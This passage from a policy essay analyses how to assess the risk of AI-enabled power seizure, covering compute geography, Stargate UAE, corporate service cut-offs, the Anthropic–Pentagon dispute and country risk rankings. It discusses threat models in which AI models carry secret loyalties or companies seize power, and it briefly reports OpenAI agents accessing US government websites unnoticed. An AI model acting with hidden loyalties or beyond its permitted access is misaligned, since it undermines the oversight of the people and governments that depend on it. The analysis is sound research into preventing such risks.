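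They found 225 cloud regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, of which 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, but nine of those countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the figures by owner, which look very different from the figures by location:

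| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

At least 61 of the 87 American-run regions must be outside the United States, and at least 17 of the 39 Chinese-run ones outside China. Among the providers studied, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions at home run by their own companies. This is partly a result of the method, because the study included no providers from elsewhere, and smaller local companies do exist. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic based on the study, lists only the United States and China as having domestic suppliers of AI chips and puts the American chipmakers' share above 95 percent.

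The study tells us more about who controls compute than about how much they control. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that the method records whether a type of chip is available in a region, but not how many there are. A region with a few hundred old chips counts the same as one with 100,000 new ones. The method also leaves out private clusters, which include some of the largest AI data centres in the world.

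*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tries to account for the size of data centres by weighting them by investment. It covers 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects involving AI, the American share of value was 56 percent. The study confirmed a domestic operator for only 11 percent of the total value. It found no operator for another 36 percent, so the true American and domestic shares could both be considerably higher.

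Richardson and colleagues then combined the 48 percent with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. The share that the US government might reach, either through its territory or through its companies, is

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

This may be too high, because China publishes little about its data centres, which rarely have American operators. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest projects in the Gulf were announced. More recent figures cover ownership but not location. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That is almost the same as the share of recent AI compute located in the United States, but the two figures describe different sets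 of chips, because American companies own many chips abroad and other companies own some in the United States.

### Stargate UAE

One large site shows how these kinds of control can be divided. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. It is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus announced during President Trump's visit in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. In late 2026, control of the site is divided as follows:

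| Kind of control | Holder | What the holder could do in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | The government of the United Arab Emirates | Send in troops, cut the power or nationalise the site |
| Construction and local ownership | G42, an Emirati AI company | Lock out the operators or stop building |
| Daily operation | Oracle and OpenAI | Suspend accounts or slow the service |
| Law binding the operators | The US government | Demand data or ban service to named people |
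| Chips | Nvidia, under US export licences | Withhold new chips and parts |
| Model weights | OpenAI, for its own models | Update, weaken or withdraw the model |

The table makes Emirati control look more divided than it is. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42 and is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the ruling family wanted to use the site against its opponents, neither the owner nor the host government would be likely to object. On the American side, several companies and the government would each have to allow it or fail to notice.

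Export licences give Washington considerable influence over the site's growth. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Each chip draws a little over 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 35,000 would use about 80 megawatts. A site using a full gigawatt would need more than 400,000 chips. The United States has already used this influence to get the Emirates to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, which they agreed to do in return for access to the chips.

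But the Emirates have some influence over the American companies too. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, covering uses from government permits to the investments of the state fund Mubadala. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If OpenAI cut off the Emirati government, it would lose a major customer and possibly an investor.

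A country with none of these kinds of control could still destroy the site. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Amazon's service in the region was still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times reports that the Emirates will probably spread the rest of the campus over several places and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. That would protect the machines from missiles, but it might also help the Emirati army hold them against anyone who tried to take them back.

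A country index based on where compute is located would count the whole site as Emirati. On the assumptions above, the first 200 megawatts alone would have two to three times the estimated capacity of China's Horinger campus, so a country of about 11 million people would look like a major AI power. The index would overstate what an Emirati faction could do without American consent. If the faction seized power and Washington objected, OpenAI could withdraw its models and Nvidia could stop deliveries. The faction would still have many chips and whatever open-weight models it could run on them, which would give it substantial AI capability, but not frontier AI.

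The same faction would also have the frontier models if the United States consented. The danger from the site therefore depends on relations between Abu Dhabi and Washington, which could change suddenly without affecting the Emirates' score.

The index would also miss the risk that someone in the United States could gain power in the Emirates. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. If one of those models had a secret loyalty to someone in the United States, that person could gain influence throughout the Emirati government without changing anything in the Emirates that an index would measure. Counting the site as American would not solve the problem, because the index would then fail to account for the Emirati army. Assigning half the site to each country would not solve it either,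 because soldiers and software updates are useful for different things, which a percentage cannot show.

### When companies have cut off service

Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli military unit show that an operator can act without a government order. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, with many of the recordings held in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the unit's data, and found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September, it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The United States, Israel's closest ally, had not asked for this, and the Dutch government did not make the decision either.

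The case is less encouraging as a model for stopping a coup. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the report, whereas Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once its leaders have held power for seven days. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days. Microsoft also learned about the recordings from journalists, because its privacy promises kept it from looking at what customers stored. A company that makes similar promises to an interior ministry may not learn of a coup before journalists do.

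The International Criminal Court's email is a disputed example of a government controlling a service abroad through a company based at home. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is therefore unclear who decided to disconnect him. Either way, Khan lost his account because of an American order, even though he worked in The Hague and the Netherlands hosts and supports the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

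An operator may cut off service because of a law made outside its own country. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled. The lawsuit may not have been why Microsoft restored them, but the case suggests that working courts in a host country can make a cut-off harder for a company to maintain.

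A government that ran its police and ministries on a foreign company's model would suffer far more from a cut-off than Nayara did. That would make the threat of a cut-off more powerful, but the company could also be more reluctant to carry it out, since hospitals and benefit offices might stop working along with the police. The threat would be easier to use if the company could suspend one ministry without the others.

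### States as containers and states as hubs

In *The Territorial Trap* (1994), the geographer John Agnew described the mistake behind a single country score. He argued that theories of international relations took three things for granted: that each state has full control over a fixed territory, that domestic and foreign affairs are separate, and that a society ends at its state's borders. Agnew objected that these assumptions had been roughly true only in certain times and places. Medieval rulers shared authority over the same land, and by the 1990s, companies and money moved across borders in ways that no single government directed.

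None of the three assumptions holds for Stargate UAE. The Emirates do not fully control what happens in their own territory, a decision in Washington could determine whether a seizure of power in Abu Dhabi succeeds, and some of the people with the most power over Emirati ministries may be engineers in California.

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized interdependence* that connections across borders make some states stronger. International networks tend to grow around a few central points, or hubs, because newcomers want to connect where everyone else already is. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can use it to gather information about everyone who passes through, or to shut an opponent out. This argument amounts to a reply to Agnew, although Farrell and Newman were not answering him.

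The banking network SWIFT is one of Farrell and Newman's two main examples. Banks use it to send each other payment instructions, so a bank without access struggles to do business abroad. Although SWIFT is based in Belgium and the European Union opposed new American sanctions on Iran in 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. It and the banks that own it depended on the American financial system and risked being shut out. Farrell and Newman's other example, the internet, shows that a state with jurisdiction over a hub also needs suitable institutions at home to use it. American agencies had the legal powers and organisation to collect data from internet companies, but they had no comparable system for denying foreigners access.

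Lehdonvirta and colleagues tested this account on cloud computing. They argue that the important hubs are now companies, not places, because a few companies own data centres and cables all over the world. In October 2023, the three largest American and three largest Chinese providers had 316 "availability zones", each with roughly one to three large data centres, in 37 other countries and territories. American companies owned 219 of them and Chinese companies 97.

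Countries with a history of military disputes with the United States or China were less likely to host providers from that superpower, even after the researchers controlled for trade. Taiwan, for example, imports much more from China than from the United States but hosted only American providers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that host governments have a real choice, because they can block foreign investment on their own territory and now have both American and Chinese providers to choose from.

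A host country has the most choice before construction begins. Afterwards, it can reduce its dependence only slowly and at some cost. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, described in Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, sets four levels of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the work is. American companies also sell "sovereign" products that promise more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that these often rearrange a country's dependence without removing it.

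On balance, the evidence favours Farrell and Newman. Agnew was right that a border is a poor guide to who controls what lies inside it, and a country index that counts compute by location falls into the territorial trap. But much of the control over foreign data centres has gone to the United States, and some to China, through the companies based there. Jurisdiction over hubs explains both Khan's lost account and the conditions attached to the Emirates' chips better than a general decline of the state does.

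However, smugglers have got many chips into China despite the export controls, so jurisdiction over a chip supplier gives a state only incomplete control. Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 was the company's own decision, which suggests that a hub's owner can set its own policy. None of these cases involved a host government that was prepared to take a data centre by force, which is an important gap in the evidence. Farrell and Newman's account works best for banks and email, where a hub's owner can exclude someone remotely. It may apply less well to a ruler who has the chips, a good open-weight model and an army.

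A successful coup in the United States would remove domestic checks that protect foreign users as well as Americans. American judges must approve CLOUD Act warrants, Congress can limit sanctions, and companies can challenge orders in court. Without these checks, the new rulers could try to read the data of foreign governments that relied on American companies, or cut off those governments' access to AI. How much the rulers gained would depend on whether the companies complied.

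## Whether governments restrain frontier companies or combine with them

New rulers in Washington would need American companies to read foreign governments' data for them, and an executive who wanted to seize power would need the government to miss the attempt or go along with it. Both outcomes depend on how the government and the company treat each other. If governments can always restrain their companies, assessing the state is enough. Otherwise, an assessor has to study the company too. If the two might act together, an assessor could find each safe on its own and still miss the danger.

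A little probability shows why. Let G be the event that a head of government tries to seize power, and C the event that a frontier company gives the necessary help. The chance of both is

Pr(G and C) = Pr(G) × Pr(C given G).

A president has more leverage over a frontier company than an ordinary customer does, because the government buys the company's products, controls its exports and can blacklist it. Studying the state and the company separately could miss this. Suppose a study of the state puts Pr(G) at 2 percent, and a study of the company, which might consider only ordinary customers, estimates that it would help with 5 percent of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 percent. If the company would give in to a president half the time, the result is 1 percent, ten times as high.

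A president also needs only one willing company. If four companies had equally good AI and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one would agree. A company's refusal therefore matters most when no rival can replace it.

### One author's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay in Forethought's newsletter by a writer who posts as nonplus, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Most of this risk comes from routes in which a national leader takes part. In one of the two largest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes involving only company leaders account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

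The two largest routes to a power seizure require different units of assessment. An autocracy that overtakes the democracies can mostly be studied as a state, provided its government already controls its companies. Studying governments and companies separately would work worst for a partnership between an elected leader and a company.

These numbers are the judgement of one person, nonplus, who gives wide ranges and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can make guesses consistent with one another, but it cannot make them accurate.

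The 23 percent estimate is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave the first an 80 percent chance and the second a 50 percent chance would put the overall probability at about 9 percent (0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5). The cut-off excludes a ruling committee of 30, however absolute its power, and a coup that gave a few people control of one medium-sized country.

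The choice of unit depends most on the assumption behind the 8 percent for company-only routes. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the 8 percent reflects governments stopping three-quarters of companies' attempts. If they could stop only half, twice as many would succeed, and the company-only routes would come to about 16 percent, slightly more than the other routes combined.

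The essay also differs on this point from Cotra, who is less confident that the government could stop a company with a lead of a few months.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon is the best available evidence of what happens when a frontier company refuses its own government. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept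 such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

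The Pentagon had also made a parallel designation under a different law, so the dispute went to two courts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found that designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The law firm says the judges accepted the government's argument that the risk came from Anthropic's ability to influence its own models.

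On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The full court had not yet taken the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court reverses this panel too.

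### What each side could threaten

The government's strongest advantage was that it had other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified work for any lawful governmental purpose, and Google accepted the same terms in the spring, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Some Google employees were furious, but the deal went ahead. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own models out of such work but did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI.

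Yet the government also wanted Anthropic's technology. Transformer reported that only weeks after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had shared with selected organisations. Staff at the National Security Agency were already testing it and were impressed by how quickly it found security flaws. In the same week, Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". The plans to buy more from Anthropic suggest that the government did not fully believe its own designation.

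The White House also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. It worried that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve more customers as well as the government. Transformer points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". By June, the administration had gone further and directed Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its models, according to Best Practice AI's *Anthropic Halts Models, Musk Becomes Trillionaire, and Bezos Bets on AI Shortage* (2026).

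So Anthropic no longer decided alone who had access to the strongest AI. An assessor would need to ask both the company and the government how those people were chosen.

Anthropic was in a strong enough position to refuse Hegseth's terms. Transformer reported that, about two months after the designation, investors were preparing to value the company at more than $900 billion. A smaller firm that depended on military contracts might have accepted them by the deadline, and the White House might have been less interested in repairing relations with a firm that had a worse model.

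The courts helped less than the California ruling might suggest. The 180 days that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude ended in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A company in a legal dispute can survive that kind of delay, but a judgement that arrived six months after a coup began would probably be too late to stop it.

Buying AI from several companies has a similarly mixed effect. A draft White House memo told agencies to use more than one AI provider, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This protects the government if one supplier or its executives are disloyal, but it also makes each company easier to replace. A president planning a self-coup would have less to fear from one supplier's refusal if three others already had contracts, unless all of them would refuse the same orders.

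### Who decides what is lawful

One respectable argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the government but not Amodei, so a company should not be able to veto military operations that Congress and the courts allow. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid the defence of an ally. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, criticises the White House's improvised methods but also thinks private companies should not decide alone how to deploy AI with national security uses.

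The argument is weakest in the case that matters for power seizure. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive branch is in practice the first to decide whether an order is lawful. If the president directs that whole branch, as the unitary executive theory that Rozenshtein discusses holds, the president also directs the lawyers who approve the order. A judge might later disagree, but by then the AI would have carried out the order.

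The appeals court treated Anthropic's influence over its models as a danger to the government. Anthropic could use that influence to sabotage a military operation or build in a secret loyalty, but it could also use it to make the models refuse to help with a coup. An assessor therefore cannot simply count a developer's control over its models as a safeguard or as a threat, because it can be either, depending on who is trying to seize power.

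The dispute leaves the hardest cases untested. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept lawful uses, so the dispute did not test how a company would respond if an official asked for help with something plainly illegal. The government excluded a company that refused its terms, which is much easier than forcing that company to train a model its engineers object to. Anthropic went to court and waited, so nobody has seen what a frontier company would do if it lost its case and still refused, or what this administration would do if it considered a final ruling against it dangerous.

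The dispute also does not test whether a government can see a company becoming too powerful, which is half of the reason nonplus gives for the 8 percent. Anthropic announced its terms and refused openly, whereas a company that wanted to seize power would sign the contract. There is some evidence that visibility is poor. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year, and that it had not noticed the intrusion (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The intrusion was apparently an accident, but if a company can overlook what its own agents do to government websites, it would be optimistic to expect the government to spot a deliberate and well-hidden attempt to seize power.

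### The White House commitment

On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei signed for Anthropic while the company was still in a dispute with the Pentagon.

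The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a committee of each board to evaluate the auditors' reports. All of this is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee the effort. Amodei was more guarded, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

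External audits could help, since an auditor with good access might discover that one executive can change a model's training without a second person's approval. But the report would go to the company's board, and Görgen objects that the commitment provides no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A board committee's power also depends on the company. At Anthropic, the co-founders hold just over half the votes on most matters. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has reportedly told investors that only Elon Musk can remove himself as chief executive and chairman. If so, its directors could not dismiss him in response to a damning audit.

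The government has since set up a body called the Super Intelligence Force, which held its first meeting in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. The report's three subjects do not include the misuse of AI by executives or officials to gain power. Even if the force added that subject, the reports would go to a government that might include someone involved in the misuse.

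The commitment is a weak restraint because a company that broke it would face no penalty. It is better evidence that the government and the companies depend on each other. Rugaber and colleagues note that spending on data centres has sped up the economy and lifted share prices, and that Trump repeatedly praised the executives for the growth he expected from them. A president whose popularity depends partly on that investment has a reason not to punish the companies making it. The companies also need his government for contracts, export licences and protection from other regulators.

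The commitment is a joint promise that gives neither side command of the other, so it falls short of fusion, in which the same people would make decisions for both the government and the companies. This holds although Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes Trump saying "I signed it as president" and comparing the document to a constitution. The Justice Department came closer to a joint operation in the spring, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. In that case, the federal executive and a frontier company acted together against a state government's attempt at restraint, though openly and before a judge.

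That case also shows that "the government" is several governments. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Voters can resist too. A political fund called Leading the Future had more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin found it in serious trouble three weeks before the midterm elections, with no new donations in the latest quarter, while groups in favour of AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. If the president and the companies had already merged their interests, they had not yet won over the rest of the political system.

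### Public stakes and nationalisation

Some people want the government to own part or all of the companies. In July, Trump planned to meet AI executives to discuss public stakes in their firms, which he said would "create almost a partnership with the American public". Later reporting suggested that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, Masnick (2026) attacks the plan as hypocritical and compares it to the stakes Trump has already taken in US Steel and the chipmaker Intel.

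A 5 percent stake would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's success, though it would not let a president run the company. The government would then have a reason to favour OpenAI over competitors and regulate it less strictly. This would weaken a check on the company seizing power, and it would do nothing to stop a president from seizing it.

The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for full nationalisation because a technology he calls a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that calls for central control or public ownership have accompanied every major technological revolution. Both have a point. The companies' leaders are unelected, as Ackerman's argument implies, but past demands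 for state control did not involve a technology that could replace the state's own soldiers and officials.

Nationalisation would largely remove the risk of a private executive overpowering the state, but it would also remove the people outside government who can refuse a president, publish a warning or take a cabinet secretary to court. As a rough guide, the figures from nonplus imply that even if nationalisation eliminated the whole 8 percent risk from company leaders acting alone, it would still increase the total risk if it raised the remaining 15 percent by more than about half. Whether it would do so depends on who controlled the nationalised project. A board with members from both parties and its own inspectors would probably add less risk than a director who answered only to the president.

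Nationalising the industry would also make the government's claims harder to check. At present, an outsider can compare the Pentagon's account of a contract with Anthropic's. If the supplier were part of the government too, there might be only one account, and the government could classify it.

### Why the pair is sometimes the right unit

The evidence from 2026 shows mutual dependence more than restraint or fusion. The government punished Anthropic and then looked for ways to use its best model. Anthropic sued the government while limiting access to that model at the government's request. Neither side reliably controls the other, and what each would do depends on what it could gain or lose at the time, which is a good reason to study the two together.

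The relationship also differs greatly between companies under the same president:

| Company | Relations with the Trump administration in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon's terms; the Pentagon excluded it; it sued; agencies still sought access to Mythos |
| OpenAI | Accepted the Pentagon's terms; reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake |
| Google | Accepted the Pentagon's terms despite protests by employees |
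| xAI | Accepted the Pentagon's terms; the Justice Department joined its lawsuit against Colorado |

Neither a country score nor a company's safety rating would reflect these differences. Yet if a president wanted help with a self-coup, each company's history with the government would be among the best clues to which one he would approach first. A company on good terms with the government would not necessarily agree. Selling software to an army is legal and ordinary, and a supplier that cooperates on lawful work might refuse to do anything unlawful.

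Studying governments and companies in pairs also helps with cases in which nobody breaks the law. Rose Hadshar described one such scenario to 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, but a few oligarchs behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. A country index might change little, because the institutions would still exist, and an audit of any one company might find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the dealings between companies and the government, such as officials adopting a company's proposals unchanged or a regulator dropping a case shortly after a donation.

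The approach has drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the number of companies, and some threats involve more than two parties. The White House commitment brought one president together with six companies, and a group that combined the army, one developer and one cloud provider would not fit neatly into any pair. Relationships can also change faster than an assessor can describe them. Anthropic went from supplier to excluded supplier in about ten days, and a new president could reverse the position of every company in the table.

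The pair of government and company is not always the best unit either. In China, the government appears to have much more power over companies than they have over it. In the spring it ordered Meta, an American company, to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and Meta prepared to comply. If Chinese developers are even less able to refuse than Meta was, an assessor can treat them mostly as part of the state and focus on who controls the state. Assessing the pair is most informative where each side can still refuse the other, which is currently truer of the United States than of China.

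## Whether a country ranking misdirects attention

An assessor who studies governments and companies together might still publish a country ranking, because people notice rankings. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by the CORDA team, describes indices as, above all, a way to build awareness among citizens and organisations. Critics worry that a ranking would draw attention to the wrong countries.

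A ranking orders countries by how likely a seizure of power is. According to the critics, attention should instead follow

likelihood × reach × permanence,

where reach is the number of people a successful seizure would affect and permanence is how many years it would last. The two orders can differ a great deal, because a state with strong institutions may also be the one where a seizure would do the most damage.

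### Likelihood and reach

Suppose an importing country of 30 million people has a 4 percent chance of a successful seizure each year. A leading state of 340 million has a 0.3 percent chance, and a tenth of the successful seizures there spread to all 8 billion people in the world. These numbers are invented. The expected number of people affected each year is

importing country: 0.04 × 30 million = 1.2 million

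leading state: 0.003 × (0.9 × 340 million + 0.1 × 8 billion) ≈ 3.3 million.

A ranking by likelihood would put the importing country far above the leading state, although the leading state accounts for almost three times as many people. How far the order reverses depends on the chance of spread:

| Chance that a seizure in the leading state spreads worldwide | Expected number of people affected per year |
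|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million |
| 0.8 percent | 1.2 million (equal to the importing country) |
| 10 percent | 3.3 million |
| 50 percent | 12.5 million |
| 100 percent | 24 million |

Because the break-even point is only about 0.8 percent, someone would prefer the ranking's order only if they were very confident that a coup could not spread. But that figure is sensitive to the other guesses, and would rise to about 6 percent if the importing country's chance of a seizure were 8 percent.

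The comparison changes again if there are forty such importing countries. Together they account for 48 million expected victims a year, twice the leading state's total even if every seizure there spread worldwide. A ranking that put all forty above the leading state would then correctly show where most of the expected victims are.

The relevant comparison depends on the work someone is planning. A team with time to study only one country would do more good in the leading state, other things being equal, because 3.3 million is more than 1.2 million. But if the team's work could help all forty importing countries at once, for example by drafting a model law on military AI, it should probably start with them.

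The longer a worldwide regime would last, the more the leading state matters compared with the importing countries. Suppose a regime that controls one country lasts 25 years, which is close to the recent average for dictatorships, and a tenth of the leading state's seizures spread worldwide. Measured by the total years people spend under a regime, the leading state would outweigh one importing country if a worldwide regime lasted more than about three years. It would outweigh all forty importing countries combined only if the worldwide regime lasted more than about 490 years.

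Few governments have lasted for centuries, although permanently loyal AI supporters and the self-reinforcing lead in AI that Stead and Hobbs describe could make this more likely. The case for concentrating on leading states is therefore strongest for people who think a worldwide regime could last that long, but its duration is also the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

If all forty importing countries bought their AI from one company and each still had a 4 percent annual chance of a seizure, the expected number of people affected each year would remain 48 million, but the seizures might happen at the same time. With independent risks, about one year in five would pass without a seizure, and most other years would have between one and three. If a fault or secret loyalty in the supplier's AI were the only cause, there would be a 4 percent chance each year of seizures in all forty countries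 at once, affecting 1.2 billion people. Few free neighbours might be left to intervene, and whoever controlled the supplier might control forty governments.

A shared supplier could also make prevention easier. If half of each country's risk came from the supplier's AI, better controls at that one company could reduce the expected total by 24 million people a year. The ranking would list forty risky countries without showing that they share a supplier.

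### What rankings do to attention

None of this matters much if people ignore rankings. In their *Introduction* to a set of studies on what they call global performance indicators, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that public, repeated comparisons of states are especially good at capturing the attention of senior officials and other groups at home and abroad.

Their earlier paper, *Politics by Number* (2015), examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. The report places countries in tiers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), and has had a watch list just above Tier 3 since 2004. Because the report covered only 79 countries in 2001 and added others over time, Kelley and Simmons could compare countries inside and outside it. They recorded when each country fully criminalised human trafficking between 2000 and 2011.

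In any given year, countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as those outside it. In one version of the analysis, the ratio was 1.9 for Tier 2, 4.9 for the watch list and 7.2 for Tier 3. Even Tier 1 countries were 3.4 times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep their good rating. News stories that mentioned both a country and human trafficking also became more common in the year after the country appeared in the report.

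These results do not prove that the report caused the laws. Until 2009, the State Department included a country only if it had reliable information of a significant trafficking problem there, so the included countries differed from the others from the start. Kelley and Simmons found no sign that the department had picked countries that were about to change their laws anyway, but they accept that they cannot settle the question with statistics. A country could also lose American aid over a bad rating, although this rarely happened.

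In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) used an experiment to separate the effect of a country's rank from the facts behind it. They studied the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which, until the bank discontinued it in 2021, ranked countries by how cheaply and quickly businesses could comply with regulations. They asked 150 American investment professionals to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income, taken from India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in the index, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group received no rank.

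Investors who saw a rank of 30 answered 1.13 points higher on average than those who saw 130. Those who saw no rank answered 0.98 points higher than the 130 group, but this difference shrank to 0.59 and became only marginally significant after the researchers controlled for the investors' background and where they thought the country was. Investors who saw 30 answered only 0.15 points higher than those who saw no rank, a difference that could easily be chance.

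So a bad rank deterred investors more than a good rank attracted them. If people react to risk rankings in the same way, a ranking might make them more worried about the countries at the top without making them much less worried about the United States. That would be a milder problem than the critics fear. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of a good rank, and analysts with limited time could still neglect the United States because they were busy studying other countries.

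College rankings provide better evidence about how people choose between many options. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, used natural experiments in the U.S. News rankings. They found that moving up one place increased the number of applications to a college by one percentage point. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, rankings had no effect on applications, even though readers could see the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks. People seem to respond to the order itself as well as to the information.

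However, few rankings become famous enough to have much effect. Doshi and colleagues searched more than 50,000 online media sources for mentions of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index and seven similar indices. The World Bank's index accounted for 65 percent of the mentions, and the least mentioned index for 0.3 percent. Kelley and Simmons think an indicator's influence depends heavily on its publisher's credibility. A pilot by a student group is therefore unlikely to misdirect much attention, but an official index from a large international organisation might.

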